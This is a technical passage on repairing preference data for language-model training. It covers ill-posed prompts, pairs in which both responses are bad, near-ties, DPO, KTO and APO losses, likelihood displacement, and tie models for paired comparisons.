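One experiment suggests that generating more responses to a poor prompt doesn't make up for its faults. Lee, Lee and Chang sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and scored 16 responses to each with a reward model. The best response averaged 0.150 for high-quality prompts and 0.128 for low-quality ones, a difference of nearly a fifth of the usual range of these scores. The worst responses averaged 0.092 and 0.063. The low-quality group did, however, include prompts with faults other than being ill-posed.

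A rewrite can also fail to supply the missing information. GPT-4o rewrote the needle question to ask for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears. One new response covered ear washes and biopsies, and the other covered drawing blood and injections. Both were more plausible than the earlier responses, but each was still based on a guess about the procedure. A short passage stating the needle's length would have made the original question answerable.

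For underspecified prompts, Malaviya and colleagues write the context as follow-up questions with answers. For a prompt about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions cover the budget, the preferred activities and who is travelling. They used three language models to classify whether each of 3,580 benchmark queries needed context, and 1,881 got a yes from all three. The models then generated questions and possible answers, and only the questions that all three rated important were kept. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

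With this context, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among AI judges and 3 to 5 among people. Judges also based fewer choices on surface features such as style. Some of the gain among people may come from the rating form, because those who were given the context checked each response against every follow-up answer before choosing. A checklist like this can raise agreement even if its items matter little to the user.

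Invented context can't recover what the original user meant, but the pair only needs a clear standard for comparing the two responses. The developer should vary the context across prompts. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default answers suit users in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies better than users elsewhere, and adding the same kind of user to every prompt could strengthen that tendency.

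Adding context can turn one underspecified pair into two sound ones. If the user is studying machine learning, the neural-network answer is better, and if the user is repairing a power supply, the electrical one is. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 such examples, where every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. A reward model can't do well on these pairs by favouring one response regardless of context. Existing models sometimes neglected added context, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reversals used it better than GPT-4 Turbo.

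They also show why context may be a better use of annotators' time than more votes. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses and D the model's estimate of it. With c for the true context and g for the context the model guesses,

|Δ − D| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the context, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong context. If a model judges the transformer pair perfectly under either reading, the first term is zero. The second is zero when the model guesses the right reading and 5.9 when it guesses the wrong one. All of that error comes from not knowing what the user meant, and one line of context would remove it.

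### Why a rewritten prompt needs a new label

The old label records a comparison of two responses to the old prompt. Changing only the prompt would train the model to answer the new prompt with the chosen response, which was written for the old one.

Suppose the old responses to the product request described a scented candle and a steel bottle. Once the prompt lists a tent and a stove, both responses are irrelevant, so fixing the ill-posed prompt has left a pair of two bad responses. Smaller changes can also make old responses fail. In one of Lee, Lee and Chang's examples, the original prompt asks for a sentence using five synonyms, and the rewritten version asks for five synonyms of "happy". An old response that used synonyms of "big" now fails, even if the label favoured it.

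When the developer only adds context, the old responses are sometimes still usable. The two explanations of a transformer each still answer one reading of the prompt well, so annotators can compare them again with the context added. In one of their evaluation settings, Malaviya and colleagues gave the context to the evaluators but not to the models that wrote the responses. The reviewer should repeat the acceptability check before the new comparison, because two luxury itineraries may both fail a user on a small budget.

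The new label may cost far more than the rewrite. Lee, Lee and Chang put GPT-4o's feedback and revision at about $0.0026 per prompt. At the $0.67 quoted earlier for a human judgment, one new label costs about 250 times as much. They used a reward model for the labels, which avoids that cost but passes the model's biases on to the labels.

### What happens when developers filter prompts

Most experiments remove poor prompts rather than repair them. The largest gains are in *R.I.P.* by Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who judge a prompt by the responses it produces. They reason that a vague prompt makes a model guess, so some responses will be poor and quality will vary widely. Their method keeps a prompt only if the rejected response is fairly long and scores fairly high and not far below the chosen one.

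In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A reward model picked the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. Setting all three cut-offs at the median left 4,538 prompts. The researchers also tested HelpSteer2, where people had rated two responses per prompt, and compared both results with those from a filter that used Llama 3.1 405B to grade the prompts directly. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the win rate against GPT-4 responses, adjusted for length.

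| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, useful prompts according to Llama 405B | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| WildChat, R.I.P. | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| HelpSteer2, prompts graded by Llama 405B | 5,376 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
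| HelpSteer2, R.I.P. | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

These are large improvements from less data, but removing ill-posed prompts explains only part of them. GPT-4 Turbo rated 31.6% of the WildChat prompts as low quality, and the full filter removed all of those. The limit on the reward gap, applied alone, lowered the share only to 26.5%. Two bad responses can have a small gap, as when both invent a needle length. On HelpSteer2, the best version of the filter used only the length of the rejected response.

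The filter removed some ill-posed prompts, including 804 passages of film dialogue with no instruction and 279 items that were mostly story excerpts with no request. But another 646 prompts clearly asked for a very short reply to a chat message, and the filter removed most of them because the replies were short. It also removed comic stories that Llama was reluctant to write. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applied the same length cut-off of 1,878 characters to its training data from user conversations, though few prompts that call for a one-line answer can pass it.

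In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five language models answer each prompt, had an AI judge score the answers from 0 to 9, and filtered the prompts by the variance of the scores. DPO worked better on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 than on prompts with higher variance. Training on the low-variance prompts also beat training on prompts that two language models had rated top quality, by an average of 2.2 points. After the researchers had improved the scoring and the choice of responses, adding the variance filter raised the average from 44.6 to 45.7.

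Score variance, however, is a poor test of whether a prompt is ill-posed. If five models all invent a missing needle length and all score 2, the variance is zero, so a low-variance filter keeps the prompt. The same filter may drop a clear but difficult mathematics problem that three models solve and two get wrong, because its variance is high. The experiment supports choosing prompts on which models perform similarly when building a dataset, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular prompt.

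In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to grade the prompts in five open DPO datasets from "very poor" to "excellent". Chosen responses generally had higher reward scores when their prompts were graded higher. The exception was a dataset of coding tasks, where responses to some "very poor" prompts scored well. Those prompts had contradictory requirements or missing details, but the responses contained working code based on reasonable assumptions or dummy examples. A pair can therefore still be usable when its prompt gets a low grade.

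### Rewriting compared with filtering

Lee, Lee and Chang compared the two remedies on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The model to be trained writes two responses to the prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. If the lower score is below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and explains each grade.
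3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using those explanations.
4. The model writes two new responses, and the reward model scores them.
5. The process repeats up to three times, and the reward model then labels the final pair.

A small Llama model trained with DPO on the original data had a win rate of 11.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the rewritten data raised this to 18.8%. Filtering by reward gave 9.0% and R.I.P. gave 8.6%, both worse than using all the data. Having a model improve the responses instead of the prompts gave 11.8%.

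R.I.P. probably did badly here because UltraFeedback had fewer poor prompts to remove. Djuhera and colleagues' grader rated more than 75% of UltraFeedback's prompts good or excellent, whereas WildChat contains raw user messages. The number of responses per prompt may also matter, since Yu and colleagues found larger gains from their filter with 64 than with eight. Filtering is more likely to help when prompts are plentiful and many are bad, and rewriting is more likely to help when the supply is limited.

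The gain from rewriting depends partly on the reward model. When a different one assigned the labels, the win rate rose only from 11.7% to 13.9%. GPT-4o's general skill also contributed. When it rewrote every prompt once, the win rate reached 16.2% even without the seven criteria, compared with 19.5% with them. The procedure selects prompts by their response scores, so it can rewrite a prompt that is clear but hard for the model.

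Rewriting can change the task as well. Three people compared the old and new versions of 60 prompts. The majority judged that the intent stayed the same in 66.7% of them, shifted slightly in 21.7% and shifted substantially in 8.3%, with no majority on the rest. In one major shift, a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction to chop them safely with a knife. The new prompt is easier to answer well, but it no longer trains the model to respond to a misguided request.

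### Vague prompts from real users

The corkscrew example supports a broader objection to cleaning prompts. Real users write vague, incomplete and mistaken requests, so a model trained only on cleaned prompts may handle real conversations badly.

The benchmark gains don't show whether a model handles vague prompts well. R.I.P. improved the score on WildBench, but the real user queries in that benchmark were selected to be challenging and aren't necessarily vague. AlpacaEval contains underspecified queries, but a judge without context has to guess what the user meant. Some judges may also penalise the right behaviour, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, where asking for clarification scored lower than covering several interpretations. A model could stop asking useful questions and still improve on such a benchmark.

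There is some evidence that strict filtering removes useful material. Djuhera and colleagues first built a mixture of 170,000 pairs, keeping only prompts graded good or excellent and also filtering by reward and difficulty. A Llama model trained on this mixture scored 79.4 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 80.4 for the best original dataset. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs raised the score to 80.2, and adding another 3,000 pairs with high reward scores but prompts of only "average" quality raised it to 81.1. Those 3,000 pairs also added more information-seeking and reasoning tasks, so the improvement may come from the tasks rather than the looser standard. IFEval mostly tests explicit instructions, so these scores don't measure whether the model became better with vague ones.

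The objection justifies keeping vague prompts, but not bad pairs. Comparing two responses that each guess which product the user meant doesn't teach a model how to handle an incomplete request. The developer can keep the prompt as the user wrote it, discard the responses and label, and create a new pair in which one response addresses the missing information. For "Write descriptions for these products", the chosen response could ask for the list and the rejected one could describe a made-up candle, so the label would be correct whichever products the user meant.

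Pitis and colleagues define the value of a response to an unclear prompt as its average value across the possible intents, which helps decide whether the model should answer or ask a clarifying question. Suppose an answer that fits the user's meaning is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth 0, and a clarifying question is worth 0.8 because the user has to reply before getting an answer. If 70% of users asking about transformers mean the neural network, explaining only the network is worth 0.7, so asking is better. A short explanation of both meanings might be worth 0.9 to everyone, which would be better than asking. For the prompt with the missing products, a guess is worth almost nothing, so the model should ask. For "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", most users would accept any competent overview, so the model should answer.

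The new pairs should therefore include clear prompts where a clarifying question is the rejected response. Otherwise the model may learn to ask for details the user has already given, as in the epub example from HH. Annotators comparing a clarifying question with an answer also need to know what the user wanted, or their votes will again depend on guesses.

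## Two bad responses: drop, rewrite or score separately

Sometimes the prompt is clear but both responses fail. In the earlier example about coffee and sleep, one response contained an invented study and the other was a cake recipe. A developer can drop such a pair, supply an acceptable response, or mark both responses as unacceptable and train with a loss that uses a separate label for each. The best choice depends partly on whether one failure is clearly worse than the other.

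### What DPO learns from two failures

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, even if both responses are false or harmful. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways this can happen. With β at 0.1, each row below has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

| Log-probability of the invented study (chosen) | Log-probability of the cake recipe (rejected) | Result |
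|---|---|---|
| Up 5 | Down 5 | The invented study becomes more likely |
| Up 15 | Up 5 | Both failures become more likely |
| Down 5 | Down 15 | Both failures become less likely |

Only the last row is useful here, and nothing in the loss favours it. Each training step pushes the chosen response's probability up relative to the rejected one's, but both can still rise or fall together because the responses share words and the network shares parameters. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, DPO behaved at first like a loss that raises the chosen response's probability, and later like one that lowers both. Even when both fall, the pair doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. It could go to an honest answer about coffee or to another invented study.

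Raising the probability of the chosen response does harm when that response is worse than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen response deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. This training may make the model worse even though every label is correct. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B, so the problem also affects many pairs whose responses a user would find acceptable.

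### When one failure is clearly worse

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. One response suggests pouring in cold milk, which won't work. The other suggests mixing bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. Neither is acceptable, but a label that favours the milk is still useful, because a good answer also avoids dangerous mixtures. If the first response had suggested bleach and lemon juice instead, both would be dangerous for the same reason, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

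Reviewers can separate these cases by asking annotators which response is worse and why. The pair is worth keeping as a comparison if the annotators agree on a reason that would also matter between two good answers. Lee and colleagues found a small gain from pairs of wrong mathematics solutions, which suggests that pairs of bad responses contain some useful information, but not much.

The preference label alone is a poor guide to whether the chosen response is acceptable. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' preferences between two medical answers with their safety ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of 5,162 votes, the preferred answer was rated no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4.0% it was rated lower. But many of the equal ratings may come from pairs in which both answers were completely safe.

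### Dropping the pair

Dropping both-bad pairs is easy once a developer has a score for each response. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which describes a method for updating a model's safety behaviour, uses two filters. One requires a minimum difference in risk between the responses. The other discards any pair whose preferred response fails an absolute safety threshold, so that the model doesn't merely learn to prefer less harmful text to more harmful text. The second filter catches both-bad pairs. The first alone would keep the milk and bleach pair because the two responses differ so much in risk.

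When humans judge the pairs, the developer has to decide how many rejections are enough to remove one. HelpSteer3 removes a pair after a single "Neither response is valid" vote, which is very strict. Suppose annotators wrongly reject a sound pair 5% of the time, correctly reject a both-bad pair 70% of the time, and vote independently. With five annotators, the single-vote rule removes nearly all the both-bad pairs, but also 23% of the sound ones. Requiring three votes removes 84% of the both-bad pairs and only about 0.1% of the sound ones.

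The bigger problem with dropping the pair is that it also removes the prompt. Both responses tend to be bad when a prompt is hard for the model, so dropping these pairs leaves fewer examples of the tasks the model most needs to learn. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* takes the opposite approach in its dataset of questions on Islamic ethics. Experts marked each model response as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a prompt only if at least one response was unacceptable.

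### Supplying an acceptable response

A developer who keeps the prompt needs a good response to pair with a bad one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators could improve the chosen response by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its answer. Some records therefore rank three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

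When both responses are bad, an edit like this can provide two sound comparisons by pairing the edited response with each original. The developer can then drop the original pair, or keep it if one response was clearly worse. The edited response still has to pass the acceptability check, because it can be better than both originals and still not be good.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested automatic editing on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Llama 3 8B wrote a response to each, and GPT-4 Turbo improved it while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, Llama had counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three, and the revision corrected the number and kept the outline. In a comparison dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch.

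With the most suitable training loss for each dataset, minimal revisions raised the best checkpoint's score on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, by 7.65 points, compared with 2.45 points for responses written from scratch. With DPO, the responses written from scratch lowered the score by at least 5 points at every checkpoint. Both sets of chosen responses came from the same strong model, so their quality can't easily explain the gap. A response written from scratch also differs from the original in style, length and structure, and the model can learn those differences instead of the correction.

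In AIR, He and colleagues found a similar problem. They used good responses from other models as chosen and poor responses from the model being trained as rejected. A developer creates the same kind of pair by replacing one of two bad responses with an outside answer. The model averaged 16.9 across three benchmarks before preference training and 15.9 after training on these pairs. It averaged 29.4 when the chosen and rejected responses each came from a mixture of sources. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial patterns that distinguished its own responses from the others.

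One solution is to get the good response from the model itself. For its safety pairs, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse, and adopted the model's own. This only works if the model can give an acceptable answer with some help. If it doesn't know the research on coffee and sleep, a better system prompt may only make its made-up answer more convincing.

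Experts can handle the harder cases, but slowly. Seven experts spent about a year producing roughly 2,800 responses for the Islamic ethics dataset, about 400 each. They edited a model's response when it gave them a useful start, and usually wrote a new one when its facts or reasoning were fundamentally wrong.

The developers also tested how much the preference pairs added beyond the expert responses alone. They first used the expert responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. On 150 new prompts, expert assessors preferred the fine-tuned model in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. The developers then added about 5,400 preference pairs built from the expert responses and the unacceptable ones. Assessors preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgments and the fine-tuned model in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant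 (p = 0.166). Most of the measurable benefit came from training on the expert responses, so a developer who has paid for one should try fine-tuning on it as well as using it in a preference pair.

### Marking each response as unacceptable

The third remedy needs no new text. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss that takes one response at a time with a verdict of desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose work on gains and losses inspired it. Let r be the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, and z a reference point that estimates how far the model has drifted overall. With equal weights, the loss is

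- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a desirable response
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an undesirable response

On the coffee question, both responses get the second loss, so training pushes both down. With β at 0.1 and z at zero, a fall of 20 in log-probability takes a response's loss from 0.5 to 0.12, and further falls reduce it only slightly. The loss doesn't compare the two responses, so it suits pairs where picking the less bad one would be arbitrary.

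Ethayarajh and colleagues produced their verdicts for KTO by labeling every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They call this a naive assumption, and on pairs where both responses are bad, it does more harm than DPO. DPO only requires the invented study to become more likely relative to the cake recipe, but KTO with these labels would treat the invented study as a good answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a score threshold when ratings are available. The yes-or-no question about each response on a re-annotation form provides the verdicts directly.

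Marking both-bad pairs this way leaves more undesirable responses than desirable ones, and KTO can compensate with weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the desirable responses be 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With 8,000 desirable responses and 12,000 undesirable ones, each desirable response would get a weight of 1.5 to 2.25 if each undesirable one has a weight of 1. They suggest that giving undesirable responses more weight may work better for goals such as preventing toxic output. In one test they discarded 90% of the desirable responses, and the resulting Llama 7B model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. The remaining 10% matter because bad responses alone don't show the model what to write instead.

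Later comparisons of KTO and DPO are mixed. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated Llama 3 8B models trained on UltraFeedback. The KTO model had a length-adjusted win rate of 4.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for DPO, but averaged 62.6 against DPO's 62.1 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. With Mistral 7B, KTO averaged 59.7 on those tests and DPO averaged 56.8. These results don't test whether KTO helps with pairs where both responses are bad, because UltraFeedback doesn't label whether each response is acceptable.

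KTO discards the comparison, which is a waste when one failure is clearly worse. Anchored preference optimization, or APO, keeps it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two versions. Let C and R be β times the change in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The losses are

- APO-zero: σ(R) − σ(C)
- APO-down: σ(C) − σ(C − R)

APO-zero raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further. At the first step of APO-down, the effects of the loss's two terms on the chosen response cancel, so only the rejected response falls. The chosen response starts to fall too as the gap between them grows. If the two could move freely, the chosen response would settle at about half the rejected response's fall, because the slopes of the two terms are equal there. For the blocked drain, APO-down would make the milk less likely and the bleach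 mixture even less likely.

The table shows the average change on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard across 18 checkpoints of Llama 3 8B. In one dataset, most chosen responses came from weaker models. In the other, they were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions.

| Loss | Chosen responses mostly from weaker models | Chosen responses revised by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.74 | −1.68 |
| Paired version of KTO | −2.89 | +0.79 |
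| APO-zero | −1.99 | +2.93 |
| APO-down | +0.64 | −5.22 |

The best loss in each column was also the best on the test's August version. APO-down's lead over DPO in the first column is small, about the size of the variation between checkpoints, but using the wrong version of APO clearly made results worse. A developer should therefore sort the pairs before choosing a loss, rather than apply APO-down to a whole mixed dataset. The weaker models' responses may have been acceptable to users, so this experiment doesn't show that APO-down solves the problem of pairs with two bad responses.

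### Does quality matter when the gap stays the same?

Two studies disagree on whether it matters if the responses in a pair are both good or both bad, given the same gap in quality between them. He et al. found a large effect, while Pang et al. found almost none.

He and colleagues divided their pairs into three groups by the AI judge's score for the chosen response: 8 or more out of 9, exactly 7, and 6 or less. They kept the distribution of score gaps the same in each group, so a 9 against a 7 in one group might correspond to a 3 against a 1 in another. After DPO, the model trained on the high group beat the one trained on the low group by an average of 9.35 points across the benchmarks, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. The high group also did better when they repeated the experiment with a Qwen model as the scorer.

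Pang and colleagues removed the score gap altogether by picking 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score. They then ran DPO on each set. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | After high-scoring pairs | After low-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
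| Mistral 7B | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |

Training on low-scoring pairs gave slightly better results with one model and slightly worse results with the other. Most of the study's other AlpacaEval results have standard errors of 0.6 to 1.3 points, so neither difference means much.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. When both responses have the same score, the label is close to arbitrary, and DPO has no direction of improvement to learn, even if both responses are excellent. Pang and colleagues' test therefore shows that high-quality responses do little without a real preference between them. AIR measured whether a real preference between good responses is more useful than one between bad responses, which Pang and colleagues' test can't show.

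The amount of training also differed greatly. AIR used 30,000 pairs in batches of 16, which gives about 1,875 updates. Pang and colleagues' main runs used batches of 128, and at that size 2,000 pairs give only about 16 updates. Harm that would build up over a larger dataset could easily fail to appear in such a short run.

AIR's 9.35 points don't measure the harm from both-bad pairs either, because its low group included chosen responses that scored 6, not far below the starting model's own average of 6.69. But every chosen response in that group scored below this average, so the result fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' warning about raising the probability of responses that are worse than the model's own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response and much less on the quality of the rejected one.

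Prompts may also explain some of the gap. The link Djuhera and colleagues found between prompt quality and reward scores also holds for rejected responses, so AIR's low group probably contained more poor prompts. Matching the score gaps doesn't remove this difference in prompts.

The 9.35-point difference is also between two extremes. When He and colleagues added a preference for high scores to a dataset they had already improved in other ways, the average across five benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 44.0. That 1.4-point rise is a better guide to what a developer might gain by filtering. A direct test would train on the same prompts with confirmed both-bad pairs left in, dropped, rewritten or marked as unacceptable.

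### The threshold moves over time

All three remedies require someone to decide whether a response is acceptable, and people's standards can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this change in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Chatbot Arena, where users can vote for either response, a tie, or "both are bad".

Their model of a vote is a simpler relative of the outside option described earlier. A voter with threshold t rejects two responses of perceived quality q₁ and q₂ if

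max(q₁, q₂) < t

and otherwise compares them. If the models stay the same, rejections can rise because voters raise t, because they notice more faults and so perceive lower quality, or because something else makes the responses worse, such as harder prompts.

Chen and colleagues used only model versions that don't change, such as dated releases and models with published weights. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models. They then estimated how the verdicts on each pair changed over time.

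The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, which accounts for almost all of the increase, while the share of ties hardly changed.

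The ranking of the models was much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but that year has few votes and covers a small set of early models.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

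- Harder prompts don't seem to be the cause. The rise was 1.57 points a month after adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length, and 1.30 on easy prompts in English. The data contain no prompt text, though, so some changes could have escaped these controls.
- Companies might have altered how they ran a fixed model. Among models whose responses stayed about the same length, the rise was still 1.16 points a month.
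- Changes to the website don't explain it either, because rejections also rose between one change and the next.
- The rise is not just a matter of new voters replacing old ones. Voters followed for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when judging the same pair of models again.

The later people joined, the harsher they also were from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved. Over the same period, the models on the site improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of rejections barely changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%.

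Voters were no harsher on the vote right after seeing a strong model, so any adjustment seems to be gradual. The study can't separate a higher threshold from closer reading, and it identifies voters by network address, though one address may not always be one person. It ends in August 2024, and Arena's users are unusually interested in AI, so the rate of 1.71 points a month may not apply to later years or to paid annotators.

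Anyone cleaning the data needs to know when a "both are bad" label was made. If a developer combines labels from 2023 and 2024, similar responses may count as acceptable in one batch and unacceptable in the other. This is a particular problem for KTO, which trains directly on whether each response was judged acceptable. Labels that only record which response is better should be less affected.

Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift for each of 18 models using only votes on other models, then subtracted it, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can measure the shift better with fixed reference pairs, by including the same prompts with the same responses in every round of annotation. This also keeps the task fixed.

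Suppose annotators reject both responses in 15% of the reference pairs in January and 24% in July. If they also reject both in 30% of the new pairs in July, the rate by January's standard is about 21%. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which verdicts to change. To identify those, the developer needs a score for each response, and can then adjust the cut-off until 15% of the reference pairs fail again. January's standard is right for comparing two batches of data, but July's may be better for training a model that people will use in July.

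The "both are bad" label also needs to stay separate from ties, which call for a different repair. Of all the blind votes in the study period, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. A single "no winner" category would cover 35.7% of the votes, and nearly half of those would be rejections of both responses. On the unchanged models, this category would have grown by about 1.6 points a month, and a developer could easily have concluded that the responses were becoming more alike.

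## Near-ties: relabel, down-weight or drop

Once a developer has separated out the "both are bad" votes, most of the remaining ties are pairs of usable responses. The text needs no repair, so the developer only has to decide what to do with the label. The developer can drop the pair, lower its weight in training, record a tie, or train the model to write one of the responses without comparing it to the other.

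### Why a coin-toss label still moves the model

When annotators have to choose between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", the result is close to a coin toss. If 55% of people prefer the longer answer, 45% of labels from a single annotator will favour the shorter one.

DPO still pushes the margin towards the recorded winner in a near-tie, because its weight on a pair never reaches zero. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback, where the prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses describe a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 scored both 8.5. The chosen response also ends with "Confidence: 95%", so the model learns to favour stating a confidence level.

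Random labels on tied pairs would roughly cancel out, but labels that follow a consistent pattern, such as HelpSteer3's rule for ties, don't. In their study of ties in DPO, Chen and colleagues saw something close to cancellation, as the model gained almost no margin on tied pairs during training. But DPO lowers a pair's weight only as its margin grows, so the tied pairs kept a high weight throughout, and the model also gained much less margin on the clear pairs.

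DPO can also exaggerate a slight but real preference. If a share p of people prefer response a to response b, Chen and colleagues show that an ideal DPO model would satisfy

π(a | x)/π(b | x) = π₀(a | x)/π₀(b | x) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

At p = 50%, the last factor is 1 and the model keeps the ratio it started with. At 55%, the factor is 7.4 with β at 0.1 and about 500 million with β at 0.01, the value in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Real training stops far short of this, but with a low β, a small preference can still change the ratio a lot.

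### When both responses become less likely

As the coffee example showed, DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), Razin and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO could make the chosen response less likely, especially when the two responses were similar.

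A little algebra shows why similarity matters. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients ∇ ln π(c | x) and ∇ ln π(r | x). A small DPO step moves the model's parameters along g_c − g_r, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

- |g_c|² − g_c · g_r for the chosen response
- g_c · g_r − |g_r|² for the rejected response

The chosen response becomes less likely if g_c · g_r is larger than |g_c|². This requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient and the two gradients to point in similar directions, as they tend to when the responses share most of their wording. For example, if g_c has length 1 and g_r has length 1.5, the cosine of the angle between them must be greater than 2/3.

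| Cosine similarity of the gradients | Change in chosen response | Change in rejected response | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.85 | −2.10 | +2.95 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |

The gap widens in both rows, but in the second row the model also becomes less likely to write either response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the lost probability moves towards responses unlike those in the training data.

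Pairs can also interfere with each other. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. It also raised the probability of other responses with a similar meaning. Over a whole dataset, these side effects reach the responses in related pairs, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement.

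Responses of similar quality don't always have similar wording, though researchers often treat displacement as a problem of near-ties. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15" are almost identical texts, but one is wrong. Two birthday poems can be equally good without sharing a line. On UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with closer ratings tended to have responses that were further apart in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model. They thought this was counterintuitive and suspected the embedding model, but the result at least shows that a small rating gap is a poor way to find the pairs most at risk of displacement.

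Razin and colleagues' filter uses the model's internal representations to measure how similar the responses are. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that removing the pairs this filter flags can reduce displacement more than adding supervised fine-tuning to the loss. Reducing displacement doesn't necessarily produce better answers, though. In Pang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.1% when filtering kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when it kept half. Three modified losses designed to prevent displacement scored below 5%.

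### Adding a tie to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie, but two extensions from the statistics of paired comparisons do.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967. In the ordinary model, a judge perceives the difference in scores, d = s(x, a) − s(x, b), plus some random noise, and picks a if the total is above zero. With noise from a logistic distribution, this happens with probability σ(d). Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive differences smaller than a threshold α and call those a tie. Response a now wins only if the perceived difference is above α, and b wins only if it is below −α:

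- P(a wins) = σ(d − α)
- P(b wins) = σ(−d − α)
- P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

The tie parameter is ν = exp α. When two responses are equal (d = 0), each wins with probability 1/(1 + ν), and they tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). When ν = 3, equal responses tie half the time. Setting ν to 1 removes ties and restores the Bradley-Terry model.

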